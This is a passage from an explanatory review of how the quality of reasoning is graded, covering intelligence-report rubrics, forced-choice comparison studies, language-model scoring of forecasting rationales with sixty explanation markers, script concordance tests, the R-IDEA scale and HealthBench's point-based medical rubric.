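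Adding up the ratings creates another problem. Eight of the standards are scored from 0 to 3, so a report that gets 0 for logic could still total 21 out of 24. Van Gelder does not know whether ODNI calculates totals, but SWARM did in its research. Multiplying the ratings would give that report a total of zero, but would do the same to an otherwise excellent report that lacked a chart. Mark Burgman, one of van Gelder's colleagues, favors rules, such as requiring excellent logic for an excellent overall rating. Marcoci and colleagues tried a rule-based system in 2018, and after practice its results correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.61 for simple addition. The comparison used only 13 reports, so the difference is weak evidence about which method is better.

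Another SWARM researcher, Ashley Barnett, suggested the opposite approach. In the method van Gelder describes, reviewers look for specific flaws and record where each one occurs and how serious it is. A single "fatal" flaw is enough for a rating of poor. One such specific flaw is "selecting on the dependent variable", which means looking only at cases where the outcome occurred. The adviser would make this mistake by concluding that charges work after studying only cities where traffic had fallen. Other cities might have had charges too without any fall in traffic.

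With flaw-counting, a reviewer who finds a fatal flaw on the first page can stop there, and the author gets a list of things to fix. Van Gelder also hopes that looking for specific flaws will make reviewers less swayed by good writing or by already knowing the right answer. The method was at an early stage when he described it, and a likely weakness is that an author who says very little gives reviewers little to object to. "The situation could develop in several ways" contains no error of logic, so reviewers would have to count missing judgments and alternatives as flaws. They would then be back to checking whether the report contains everything it should. Flaw-counting seems better suited to deciding whether a draft needs more work than to ranking finished reports.

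### Choosing the better of two arguments

Readers can compare two arguments and pick the better one instead of scoring each. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) tested whether the arguments readers pick also have more accurate answers. They had teams solve 17 problems with known solutions and write rationales, the reasons for their answers. They collected 279 rationales, averaging 162 words each. Readers saw a problem and two teams' rationales for it, and chose the one that justified its answer better.

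When two answers differed in accuracy, the 218 novices, who were recruited online, chose the rationale for the more accurate one 62.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Six experts, who had taught logic and held or were completing postgraduate degrees in logic or the psychology of reasoning, did so 74.4% of the time. Part of that gap arose because the experts judged only nine of the problems. In a separate analysis limited to those nine, novices chose the more accurate answer's rationale 66% of the time and experts 76%. Two novices judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time, and two experts 81%.

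The averages hide large differences between problems.

| Problem | Teams' answers that were correct | Novices picked the more accurate side | Experts picked the more accurate side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a visual pattern | 94% | 98% | 93% |
| Criticizing an argument (first problem) | 78% | 87% | 96% |
| Drawing conclusions from syllogisms | 90% | 77% | 92% |
| Identifying the source of a text | 17% | 74% | not tested |
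| Finding where and when a photo was taken (first problem) | 62% | 60% | 65% |
| Predicting the next move in a checkers game | 67% | 52% | not tested |
| Estimating the number of candies in a jar | 23% | 51% | not tested |
| Working out a probability from two groups | 7% | 52% | 44% |
| Criticizing an argument (second problem) | 86% | 36% | not tested |

Experts did worse than chance on the probability problem, and novices did worse on the second argument. The probability problem describes a mystery person who comes from one of two groups of 100 people each. In Group A, 20% have a flying license, and in Group B, 60% do. The person has no license. Group A has 80 people without a license and Group B has 40, so the chance that the person belongs to Group A is 80/120, or 67%.

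One team gave this answer in a few plain sentences. Another team named Bayes' theorem, defined its symbols and correctly calculated 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 25%, which would be the right answer for a person who has a license. The team then chose Group B, joking that it "seems more down to earth". A reader who checks the formula but forgets the question could easily prefer this rationale. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that the experts struggled because so few answers were correct. This is plausible, since most pairs must have consisted of two wrong answers, one closer to the truth than the other.

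The 36% for the second argument depends on a handful of wrong rationales, because most teams got that problem right. It may reflect those texts more than readers in general. Still, it shows that readers can favor a wrong answer when it comes with appealing reasons. If each reader independently has a 36% chance of picking the right side, a majority of three will pick it only 30% of the time, and adding more readers lowers that further.

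Tests that use puzzles probably overstate how well readers would judge the reasoning in a real assessment. The readers could see the problem, so they could sometimes solve it themselves and pick the rationale with the right answer, even if its reasons were poor. This is easy with a visual pattern, where novices were right 98% of the time, but much harder with the jar of candies or the checkers game, where they were practically guessing. Estimating a foreign leader's intentions is more like the checkers game, and some of the evidence may be secret or missing.

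The features of a rationale that went with accuracy also varied from problem to problem. In the nine problems that both groups judged, longer rationales tended to have more accurate answers, with a correlation of 0.27. The experts' choices correlated more strongly with accuracy, at 0.41, as did the novices', at 0.34. Marcoci and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict accuracy from features of the wording. It worked fairly well on new rationales for familiar problems, but on unfamiliar problems it struggled to predict accuracy as well as word count did. Tournaments in which readers rate the reasons behind real forecasts are more comparable to expert reports, and in the one that Karvetski and colleagues studied, length was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

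Comparing texts in pairs can be quick, even for an office with many texts. Novices typically took 9 seconds over a choice and experts 14, though they had often read the texts before. Comparing every pair among 100 rationales takes 4,950 choices, but if A beats B and B beats C, an organizer can assume that A beats C. Sorting the rationales this way takes about 1,993 choices in total, with three readers judging each pair. It doesn't work well with one reader per pair, because an early mistake can put a rationale in the wrong part of the ranking. The larger obstacle is that the method needs several answers to the same question, and an agency usually has one report on a subject. A ranking also can't show whether even the best report is good enough to act on.

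### REASON and reports drafted with AI

IARPA has tried to improve reports before they reach a reviewer. Its REASON program, which it planned to fund for nearly four years, aims to build software that comments on an analyst's draft. IARPA (2022) compares the software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. According to HSToday, the program defines evidence as information for or against a judgment and reasoning as the stated justification, and it considers reasoning weak if it fails to support the judgment or contains logical flaws. The analyst would still write the report, but the software would point out relevant evidence the analyst had not considered and help determine which explanation had the most support.

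IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the example of "Curveball", whose fabricated claims were the source of nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted the contrary evidence, and policymakers never heard about the fabrications. Software that searched for contrary evidence might have helped, but only if it had access to the doubts. Marcoci and colleagues recount that the one American intelligence official who had met Curveball did warn the CIA. The deputy chief of its Iraq task force replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. A reader who judges only the finished report can't see a warning that was left out, and may rate the report highly for reasoning well from the remaining evidence.

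IARPA promised that an independent team would test whether the software leads to better reports. The test would need to include problems with known answers, because if reviewers only graded the reports, analysts could get higher marks by adding the headings and caveats that reviewers like.

Box-ticking is a more serious problem now that language models can write whole drafts. A section on alternative explanations used to suggest that the analyst had at least considered some. A model can write that section in seconds, with the approved probability words in place, even if the analyst has considered none. Reviewers can therefore no longer treat a report's form as evidence of the work behind it.

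Intelligence agencies have begun to require disclosure of AI use. In December 2024, ODNI signed a citation standard for open-source and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that the standard covers services that use AI, and MeriTalk reports that it includes instructions for officers on citing AI-generated reports. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes maps and satellite images, goes further with products that no human has worked on. Freedberg (2025) reports that the agency surrounds them with a template reading "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. Reports written jointly by an analyst and a model are harder to label because readers also need to know which judgments the analyst checked.

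Reviewers should hold AI-drafted reports to the same standard of reasoning as any other, since an argument is no weaker because a machine drafted it. It makes sense to grade the argument before learning who or what wrote it, so that neither distrust of AI nor admiration for it affects the grade. Reviewers should then find out how the draft was produced and spend more time on what can't be judged from the text alone. They can check whether each cited source supports its claim and search for important evidence that the draft omits. They can also ask the analyst, without the draft at hand, which assumption matters most and what would change the conclusion. An analyst who can't answer has not yet made the judgment, even if the report would score well on all nine standards.

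## Quality of reasoning as measured by language models

A language model can score a short rationale for less than a cent, and researchers can check its scores against outcomes before anyone relies on them. They first use forecasts with known outcomes to find which features of the rationales are associated with accuracy, and can then look for the same features in judgments that nobody can check. For example, if forecasters who mention similar past cases are right more often, an intelligence assessment that mentions such cases might deserve a little more trust. This works only if the features are associated with accuracy in both kinds of writing, and the main tests so far have all used forecasts.

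### Counting words

Early methods for measuring the quality of reasoning in text counted words. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on a public forecasting website. The accurate group wrote longer rationales, used more numbers, quoted outside sources more often and expressed uncertainty more often. A program given only the text identified a forecaster's group correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Phrases like "it seems unlikely" predicted that a forecaster was in the more accurate group, and phrases like "it will be" predicted the less accurate one. With 1,000 forecasters in each group, including more of middling accuracy, the program was right about 65% of the time.

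Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, looked for particular habits of thought. One was the use of a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often an event happens. When asked whether North Korea would soon launch a medium-range missile, one forecaster speculated that Kim Jong Un wanted attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was two years earlier, which gives at least a rough frequency. The researchers trained a program to recognize comparison classes from words such as "average", "last" and "year". They also used an existing tool to measure dialectical complexity, the weighing of conflicting considerations, often marked by words like "however".

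In data from a four-year tournament, forecasters' accuracy correlated at 0.32 with the comparison-class score and at 0.28 with dialectical complexity. In the last year, forecasters also ticked a box if they had used a comparison class. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that the program's score correlated more strongly with accuracy than these self-reports did (0.33 versus 0.15).

Some of the other word counts did not correlate consistently with accuracy across the two tournaments. For tentative words such as "perhaps", the correlation was 0.17 in one and 0.03 in the other. Word counts are also a crude measure of reasoning. For example, "The average voter was angrier last year" contains three words that suggest a comparison class, but it doesn't compare the case with anything.

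### Sixty markers

A language model can look for a pattern of reasoning regardless of how the writer words it. In the 2026 study cited earlier for its findings on length, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues described sixty such patterns in plain English, which they called Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). The markers cover biases, analytical methods, the use of sources, the fit between the reasons and the forecast, the framing of the explanation and the handling of uncertainty. Before the main analysis, the researchers recorded whether they expected each marker to be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither.

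The rationales came from a tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters wrote 424,764 of them, but many were stock phrases. "Affirming prior forecast" alone appeared over 37,000 times. The researchers kept each person's first rationale on each yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words, which left 55,463. Half of these were no longer than 35 words.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, received each rationale together with the question, the rules for settling it, the date and the forecast. It scored all sixty markers at once, giving 0 for no evidence of the pattern, 1 for partial or mixed evidence and 2 for clear evidence. Scoring all the rationales cost about $400.

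One question was whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster put the chance at 2%, writing that time was running out, that the United States still insisted on discussing nuclear weapons, and that Kim had not shown he was willing to discuss them. Karvetski and colleagues print this example without the model's scores, so the scores in the table are based on one interpretation of their definitions. They estimated the weights, as explained below the table.

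| Marker | What the model looks for | Likely score | Weight for single forecasts | Weight for forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and rationale align | The number fits the reasons | 2 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| Timing | The forecaster takes account of the time left | 2 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Inevitable or impossible | The forecaster treats the outcome as inevitable or impossible | 0 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
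| Statistical reasoning | The forecaster uses past cases or data | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Extreme confidence | The forecaster states that the event will or will not happen | 0 | −0.019 | 0 |
| Confirmation bias | The forecaster cites evidence for one outcome and seeks none for others | 1 | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Simplification bias | The forecaster oversimplifies a complex situation | 1 | −0.005 | −0.036 |
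| Inside view | The forecaster considers only the present case | 2 | 0 | −0.027 |

To turn the scores into one number, the researchers first dropped ten markers that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. They then used a method called LASSO regression, which chooses weights that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ Σ |weight|

With fifty markers, an ordinary regression could fit noise in the data. The λ term penalizes large weights and sets the least useful ones to zero, leaving 19 markers for single forecasts and 20 for forecasters. Each weight multiplies a marker's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, so a rationale one standard deviation above average on "extreme confidence" loses 0.019. The researchers divided the questions into five groups and scored each group with weights learned from the other four, so that no rationale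 was scored with weights learned from its own question.

The weights would make poor advice for writers because some markers overlap so much that their weights can only be interpreted together. For example, "extreme confidence" lowers the score for a single forecast and "inevitable or impossible" raises it, but a flat statement that the talks cannot happen would probably count as both.

For single forecasts, accuracy meant how much better a forecast did than the crowd:

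crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

The crowd's forecast was the median of the previous eleven forecasts by different people. Suppose it was 5% when the forecaster said 2%. If the talks didn't resume, the forecaster beat the crowd by 0.002, and if they did, the forecaster lost by 0.058. Comparing forecasts made at about the same time is fairer than using raw Brier scores, because forecasting gets easier as the answer approaches. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), AI forecasters' errors also generally shrank as more information came in.

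To score each forecaster, the researchers averaged the person's daily Brier scores on each question and compared the result with everyone else's on that question. They then averaged these comparisons over a season, including only people with suitable rationales on at least ten questions. Unlike the measure for single forecasts, this one rewards people for updating their forecasts as news arrives.

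### How well the scores predict accuracy

The table gives correlations with accuracy. The word-based score combines 122 older measures, including the comparison-class program, using the same kind of regression.

| | Word-based score | Marker score |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecasts (55,463) | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Forecasters over a season (1,770) | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The researchers also predicted how individual markers would relate to forecasters' accuracy. Of the 36 markers that clearly correlated with accuracy, 34 did so in the predicted direction. One exception was "wallowing in uncertainty", or complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which correlated with slightly better accuracy.

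A correlation of 0.19 between marker scores and accuracy means that the scores account for 0.19², or 3.6%, of the variation in accuracy. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, the higher-scoring of two memos with one forecast each would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. For two forecasters with a season of rationales each, a correlation of 0.51 raises this to 67%. A manager who has only one such memo per person and knows nothing about the writers should therefore expect something like 56%.

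Much of the other 96% is luck, which no reader could remove, so it is fairer to compare the markers with other things a manager might know. Karvetski and colleagues did this by learning the weights in one season and using them in the next. The table gives the average strength of each correlation. (For updates, smaller changes went with better accuracy.)

| Indicator | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
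|---|---|---|
| Marker score | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Average size of forecast updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Word-based score | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Word count | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The marker score was slightly better than a person's track record for judging one forecast, but the track record was clearly better for judging a person, and managers who have it should rely on it first. Both figures for judging a person may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers here multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions the person answered, and people who answer many questions one season may well do so the next. The regression behind the marker score also included the number of questions as an input.

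Marker scores are more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for identifying the best ones. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted single forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average and the third-lowest by only 0.04. Accuracy improved by 0.01 from the lowest to the highest of the middle three groups, and by 0.02 across the top three. This may be partly because nearly every rationale fits its forecast at least somewhat, so the marker with the largest weight can help identify the few that don't but does little to separate the rest. A manager could reasonably send the lowest-scoring memos back for a second look, but would learn little from the difference between two good scores.

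Another test supports the same conclusion. From the first thirty forecasts on a question, the researchers kept only the ten or twenty with the highest marker scores. This barely improved the median forecast, which a few bad forecasts don't affect much. Choosing forecasters by their average marker scores over the season worked better.

The results don't depend much on which model does the scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced correlations of 0.15 for single forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. Neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-4o is current, so newer models might do better. Shuffling the order of the markers left 89.5% of GPT-4o's scores unchanged, but scoring one marker at a time left only 59.6% unchanged. When GPT-4o was asked only whether the forecast and the rationale were misaligned, it gave the top score to 497 of 500 rationales. It did nothing like this when it scored all sixty markers together.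 An office that used only five of the markers would therefore be using an untested measure.

### Markers against human readers

In the tournament's last season, forecasters on a separate platform used a checklist from their training to rate the usefulness of some of the rationales from 1 to 5. Karvetski and colleagues compared these ratings with marker scores on 5,190 rationales, using weights learned from earlier seasons. They repeated the comparison, keeping the weights from the tournament, on 42,809 rationales from a later experiment in which participants rated how much a rationale helped them update their own forecasts. The table again gives correlations with accuracy.

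| | Marker score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament: forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later experiment: single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later experiment: forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The tournament comparison was unfair to the human readers because they saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the forecast. The human readers therefore couldn't judge whether the forecast fit the reasons, which is the marker with the largest weight. The difference between 0.50 and 0.40 could also be chance, since it comes from only 141 forecasters.

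In the later experiment, the readers did slightly better than the markers on single forecasts. The reason is unclear because the questions, the forecasters and the rating instructions had all changed. Asking the readers what would help them update may have made them think harder about whether a rationale was right. The markers still did better at judging forecasters.

Readers and markers seem to notice partly different things. In the later experiment, their scores for single forecasts had a correlation of only 0.26. Given this and each score's correlation with accuracy, the best weighted mix of the two would correlate with accuracy at about 0.22, compared with 0.19 for the readers alone. By the same calculation, the best mix in the tournament would correlate with accuracy at 0.23, so adding the readers' scores to the markers' would have improved the correlation by almost nothing.

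The tournament readers generally gave higher ratings to factual, concrete rationales and lower ones to vague or gut-based ones, and these features did go with accuracy in the expected directions. But the readers did not weight the features in line with how well they predicted accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues ran one regression to predict the ratings and another to predict accuracy, using the same markers and the rationale's length in both. Length had the largest weight in predicting ratings, but a small negative weight in predicting accuracy. "Extreme confidence" had the largest weight in predicting accuracy, a negative one, but almost no weight in predicting ratings. A reader would therefore tend to prefer a 200-word rationale that declares the talks dead to a careful 40-word one, even if the longer one contains no more relevant information.

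Length also misled readers in the later experiment, where it was the best single predictor of how helpful they found a rationale. They had some reason to trust it, since people in the tournament who usually wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because they put in more effort. But a longer rationale didn't mean a better forecast. Length may also have been useful in itself, because a long list of facts can help readers make their own forecasts even if its author drew the wrong conclusion.

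The readers also often disagreed. When the researchers grouped the ratings as "above 3" or "3 and below", two readers agreed on 69% of rationales. GPT-4o and Gemini agreed on 82% of marker scores when only the presence of a marker counted. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since it is easier to agree on whether someone mentions a deadline than on whether a rationale is useful. The models may also agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

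The later experiment also produced a correlation that hindsight can't explain. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it could have included the outcomes of the tournament's questions. Because the model was also given the forecasts, it could have judged reasons more favorably when they led to the right answer. The later questions resolved in summer 2025, after the training data ended, and the correlation for single forecasts was still 0.16.

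### Good reasons and good thinking

A rationale is an imperfect record of how somebody reached a judgment. A forecaster may settle on 2% by instinct and write the reasons afterward, or may reason carefully and write down only a fraction of it. The markers can still predict accuracy when the reasons were written afterward, but a manager can draw only limited conclusions from them about how the author reasoned. A low score for statistical reasoning, for example, may mean that the author ignored past cases or just didn't mention them. Explainability raises the same question of whether an explanation reflects what produced the judgment.

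Teaching people to write rationales with the right markers might not make them more accurate either. Karvetski and colleagues could test this in part, because the tournament had randomly assigned some forecasters to training in probability. The training covered comparison classes, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. They compared 214 newcomers who received it with 199 who didn't. The trained group wrote longer rationales and scored higher on five markers after adjustment for length, including "statistical reasoning" and "fact based". But the two groups' accuracy differed by only 0.01 standard deviations.

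This result is only weak evidence against the markers. The groups were small, so the data are compatible with any effect from a harm of about 0.2 standard deviations to a benefit of the same size. In a larger sample from the same tournament, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found a small benefit from training. Four of the five markers that training raised have no weight in the score for forecasters, and the fifth, "statistical reasoning", has a weight of only 0.001, so the score gave little reason to expect trained forecasters to be more accurate. A better experiment would try to change the markers with large weights, such as oversimplification or a poor fit between the reasons and the number, and test whether accuracy changed too.

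Instructing AI forecasters has also had small effects. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many instructions. Telling models to start with how often such events happen improved their error scores by 0.011. A premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and asks why, improved them by 0.008. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of instructions tested.

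Right answers can also come with bad reasoning. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, had one language model grade the reasoning of nine others on problems with known answers. Two of the nine each solved 63.6% of a set of mathematics problems, but the reasoning scores for the solutions each was most confident in differed by 16.5 points out of 100.

### From tournaments to assessments, briefs and letters

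Karvetski and colleagues suggest adapting the markers to intelligence assessments, policy briefs and medical recommendations, while noting that it remains an open question whether they would work there. The case for using them to judge accuracy in these fields rests on four premises:

1. Marker scores go with accuracy in forecasting tournaments.
2. A language model can find the same markers in assessments, briefs and medical letters.
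3. The markers go with accuracy there too, with roughly the same weights.
4. The conclusion is the kind of thing that can be accurate or inaccurate.

The evidence from tournaments is good. The researchers registered their main analysis in advance, the sample is large, and the weights kept most of their value in the later experiment, which used new questions, new forecasters, and a different kind of forecast (a range of values instead of a probability). But the Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the researchers work, ran that experiment, so a test by an independent team would be useful.

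Finding the markers in other documents is difficult. A typical tournament rationale is a few sentences by one person about one number. An intelligence assessment may contain dozens of judgments, and editors will have made it follow official standards. If every assessment describes its sources and sticks to facts, those markers will be present in all of them and can't distinguish good assessments from bad ones. Other markers may not apply. A urologist who recommends monitoring, or an adviser who recommends a traffic charge, may not give a probability, so the model can't check whether the number fits the reasons. Researchers had to rewrite five marker descriptions just to move from probabilities to ranges. Still, this premise is the easiest to test because the test doesn't require known outcomes. Experts could mark up a few hundred documents by hand and compare their scores with the model's.

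The weights are the weakest part of this method because they come from questions that have deadlines and for which most of the information is in the news. "Timing" helps with those questions because an event that has to happen by 1 January becomes less likely as December passes, whereas an explanation of why a government fell has no deadline. "Inside view" counts against a forecaster who discusses only the case at hand, but a urologist may be right to discuss only this patient's scan if it is unusual. Karvetski and colleagues also expected forecasters who took a source at face value to be more accurate, reasoning that using a source is better than using none. That is sensible for amateurs reading newspapers, but American analysts who took the informant Curveball at face value badly misjudged Iraq's weapons.

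Professionals probably also differ less from one another than tournament forecasters do. Anyone in the tournament could write a careless rationale, which is the kind that the markers detect best. An agency that trains its analysts and reviews their drafts should have fewer of these. If analysts' marker scores varied half as much as tournament forecasters' do, and the relationship otherwise stayed the same, the correlation of 0.51 would fall to about 0.28, and the 0.19 for single forecasts to about 0.10.

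The reasons people give in writing also depend on their goals. Tournament forecasters win by being accurate, so they have little to gain from hiding their doubts. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues point out that elsewhere people often mix analysis with advocacy and put persuasion ahead of accuracy. The adviser who wants the council to approve the traffic charge may know of a city where one failed and leave it out. The model would then score the adviser's case for the charge, which may differ a good deal from what the adviser believes. Authors who knew about the markers could also tailor their writing to them.

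Finally, some conclusions are partly value judgments. A marker score might provide some evidence about whether the adviser's charge will reduce traffic, but not about whether it is fair. An evaluator could score the prediction and the value judgment separately, but a single score for the whole brief would combine them.

Intelligence forecasts most resemble tournament questions. If the government allowed it, researchers could run a first test by applying the markers to the reasons given in the Canadian reports that Mandel and Barnes scored. They would need about 215 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.19, and about 780 to have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. The first Canadian study scored 1,514 forecasts, but many came from the same analyst or the same report, so together they provide only as much information as a far smaller number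 of independent forecasts.

In medicine, researchers could begin with diagnoses that a later test confirms or rules out. The markers would be hardest to test on policy advice. Researchers would need many briefs that made clear predictions about measures governments then adopted, and even a good result wouldn't show that the markers work for briefs about measures governments rejected.

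## Criteria written for a single case: grading medical reasoning and advice

The sixty markers and the nine standards in Directive 203 are general rubrics: evaluators apply the same criteria to every text. With a general rubric for medical letters, they might check whether the doctor discusses alternatives to the recommended treatment. The urologist's letter would pass, but so would a letter that discussed the wrong alternatives. Experts can instead write criteria for one case. For the man with low-risk prostate cancer, they might require the letter to say that monitoring involves repeat tests and that surgery can affect urinary and sexual function. A grader then needs less medical knowledge, because the experts have already decided what a good answer contains. But the grades will be unreliable if the experts choose poor criteria, and the experts have to write new criteria for every case.

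### The script concordance test

A script concordance test measures how far a new finding shifts a clinician's opinion. In an invented example, a 67-year-old man has a high level of PSA, a protein in the blood that often rises with prostate cancer, and you suspect cancer. You then learn that he had a urinary infection last week. Does this make cancer much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2)?

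An infection can also raise PSA, but it doesn't rule out cancer, so good doctors may answer differently. The test's designers therefore ask a panel of experienced clinicians to answer alone, and give partial credit for less popular answers:

credit = panel members who chose the answer / panel members who chose the most popular answer

*Online clinical reasoning assessment with the Script Concordance test* uses the example of a ten-member panel that splits six, three and one. Applied to the PSA item, the credits might be:

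| Answer | Panel members | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| −1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 | 0 | 0 |

The total score is the average credit across all the items, as a percentage. Scoring 100% requires choosing the panel's most popular answer every time, and a randomly chosen member of this panel would earn only 0.77 on the item on average. The same study recruited 26 urologists as its panel and dropped 18 items that members found confusing or irrelevant, leaving 97 items about 17 clinical situations.

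Critics object that this scoring rewards students for sharing the panel's habits. Suppose a finding is equally common in patients with and without a disease, so it should change nobody's opinion. If nine of ten panel members choose +1 because they learned in medical school that the finding points to the disease, and the tenth correctly chooses 0, a student who also answers 0 gets 0.11. Another problem arises when the panel is divided. If five members choose +1, four choose −1 and one chooses 0, the contradictory answers +1 and −1 score 1.00 and 0.80, while 0 scores 0.20. At least four members are wrong about the direction of the change, but a student who makes the same mistake still gets most of the credit.

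Designers could catch some of these errors by looking up how common each finding is among patients with and without the disease, but for many items nobody has collected those figures, which is partly why designers use a panel. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, which used a panel of 13 geriatricians, acknowledges that its scores reflect agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide for test writers, notes that experts still disagree about the best way to score the tests. Goos, Schubach and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores*, add that the rival scoring methods reflect different ideas of what the test measures.

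Script concordance marks are also hard to compare with marks from other exams. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* (Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues, 2017) compared them with marks for short written answers about clinical cases. In cardiology, 519 students averaged 13.5 out of 20 on script concordance and 11.4 on the written answers. In gynecology, 521 students averaged 10.8 and 11.4, respectively. A pass mark that suits one test may therefore be too low or too high for another.

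Researchers have also given these tests to language models. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which McCoy and colleagues used 750 items to compare ten models with students, residents and senior physicians. The models did substantially worse than on multiple-choice exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The models may be overconfident, but a model that judged the evidence correctly and used "much less likely" more freely than the panel would lose the same points.

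### The R-IDEA scale

R-IDEA is a general rubric for grading the reasoning in a clinical note. The R stands for "revised", and the other letters stand for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation and alternatives. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* describes it as a ten-point scale covering these four parts. An invented note on a woman with sudden breathlessness shows what a rater looks for.

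| Part | What the rater looks for | Example from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | The important features of the case, in brief | "58-year-old woman, two weeks after knee surgery, suddenly breathless with a swollen calf" |
| Differential diagnosis | The possible diagnoses, in order of priority | "Blood clot in the lung most likely, then pneumonia" |
| Explanation | Why the leading diagnosis fits | "Recent surgery and a swollen calf both suggest a clot" |
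| Alternatives | Why the others are possible but less likely | "Pneumonia could cause breathlessness, but she has no fever or cough" |

If a scan then shows pneumonia and no clot, the note's score doesn't change. This is sensible if a teacher wants to know whether a young doctor can set out an argument, but it means a high score can't confirm a diagnosis.

Raters agree better on the revised scale, R-IDEA, than on the original. Jiang and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.53 to 0.64 for three scores on the original and 0.84 for R-IDEA, although these come from different studies. Hospitals can apply R-IDEA to ordinary records without writing anything new for each patient. For *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians at two American institutions used two parts of the scale to rate well over a thousand admission notes by residents, so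 that researchers could build models to grade notes and give residents more feedback.

Language models tend to do well on this scale. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* (2024) compared residents with GPT-4 and a specially trained version of it. The median score was 7.0 for residents, 7.5 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for the specially trained version. There were 100 scores for residents but only ten for each version of the model, and the residents were still in training. Jiang and colleagues describe a much larger study, published in 2026 by Brodeur and colleagues, which compared a more advanced model with several hundred physicians in five experiments, including one on how well they showed their reasoning. The study also compared the model's second opinions with physicians' in a real emergency department. The model matched or beat the physicians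 at text-based triage and at reasoning under uncertainty, but it worked only from text and couldn't see or examine the patients.

Jiang and colleagues point out that scales like R-IDEA depend on people's writing being a meaningful account of their reasoning, which is doubtful for doctors and much more so for models. A model's high score is good evidence that its written argument is complete, but weak evidence about how it reached its answer.

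### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well language models answer health questions in their own words. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the benchmark contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, and that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or clinician. The model being tested writes a reply, and a second model, the grader, decides whether the reply meets each criterion physicians wrote for that conversation.

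A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply shouldn't do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official scoring, which amounts to:

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points available)

Suppose someone writes that they have had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, and physicians have written these four criteria:

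| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | +9 | Yes |
| Tells the person not to drive | +5 | Yes |
| Asks about earlier heart problems | +6 | No |
| Says that chest pain is usually harmless | −8 | Yes |

The reply scores (9 + 5 − 8)/20, or 0.30. Without the false reassurance it would score 0.70, and a reply containing only the false reassurance would score −0.40. A model's overall result is its average score across all the conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

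Because the points are added together, good advice can offset dangerous advice. If the rubric offered another 30 points for useful background and the reply earned them all, its score would rise from 0.30 to 0.72 with the false reassurance still in it. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the score of an unsafe reply, however good the rest is. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten criteria. This minimum screens out replies that cover too little, but not a thorough reply that contains one serious mistake.

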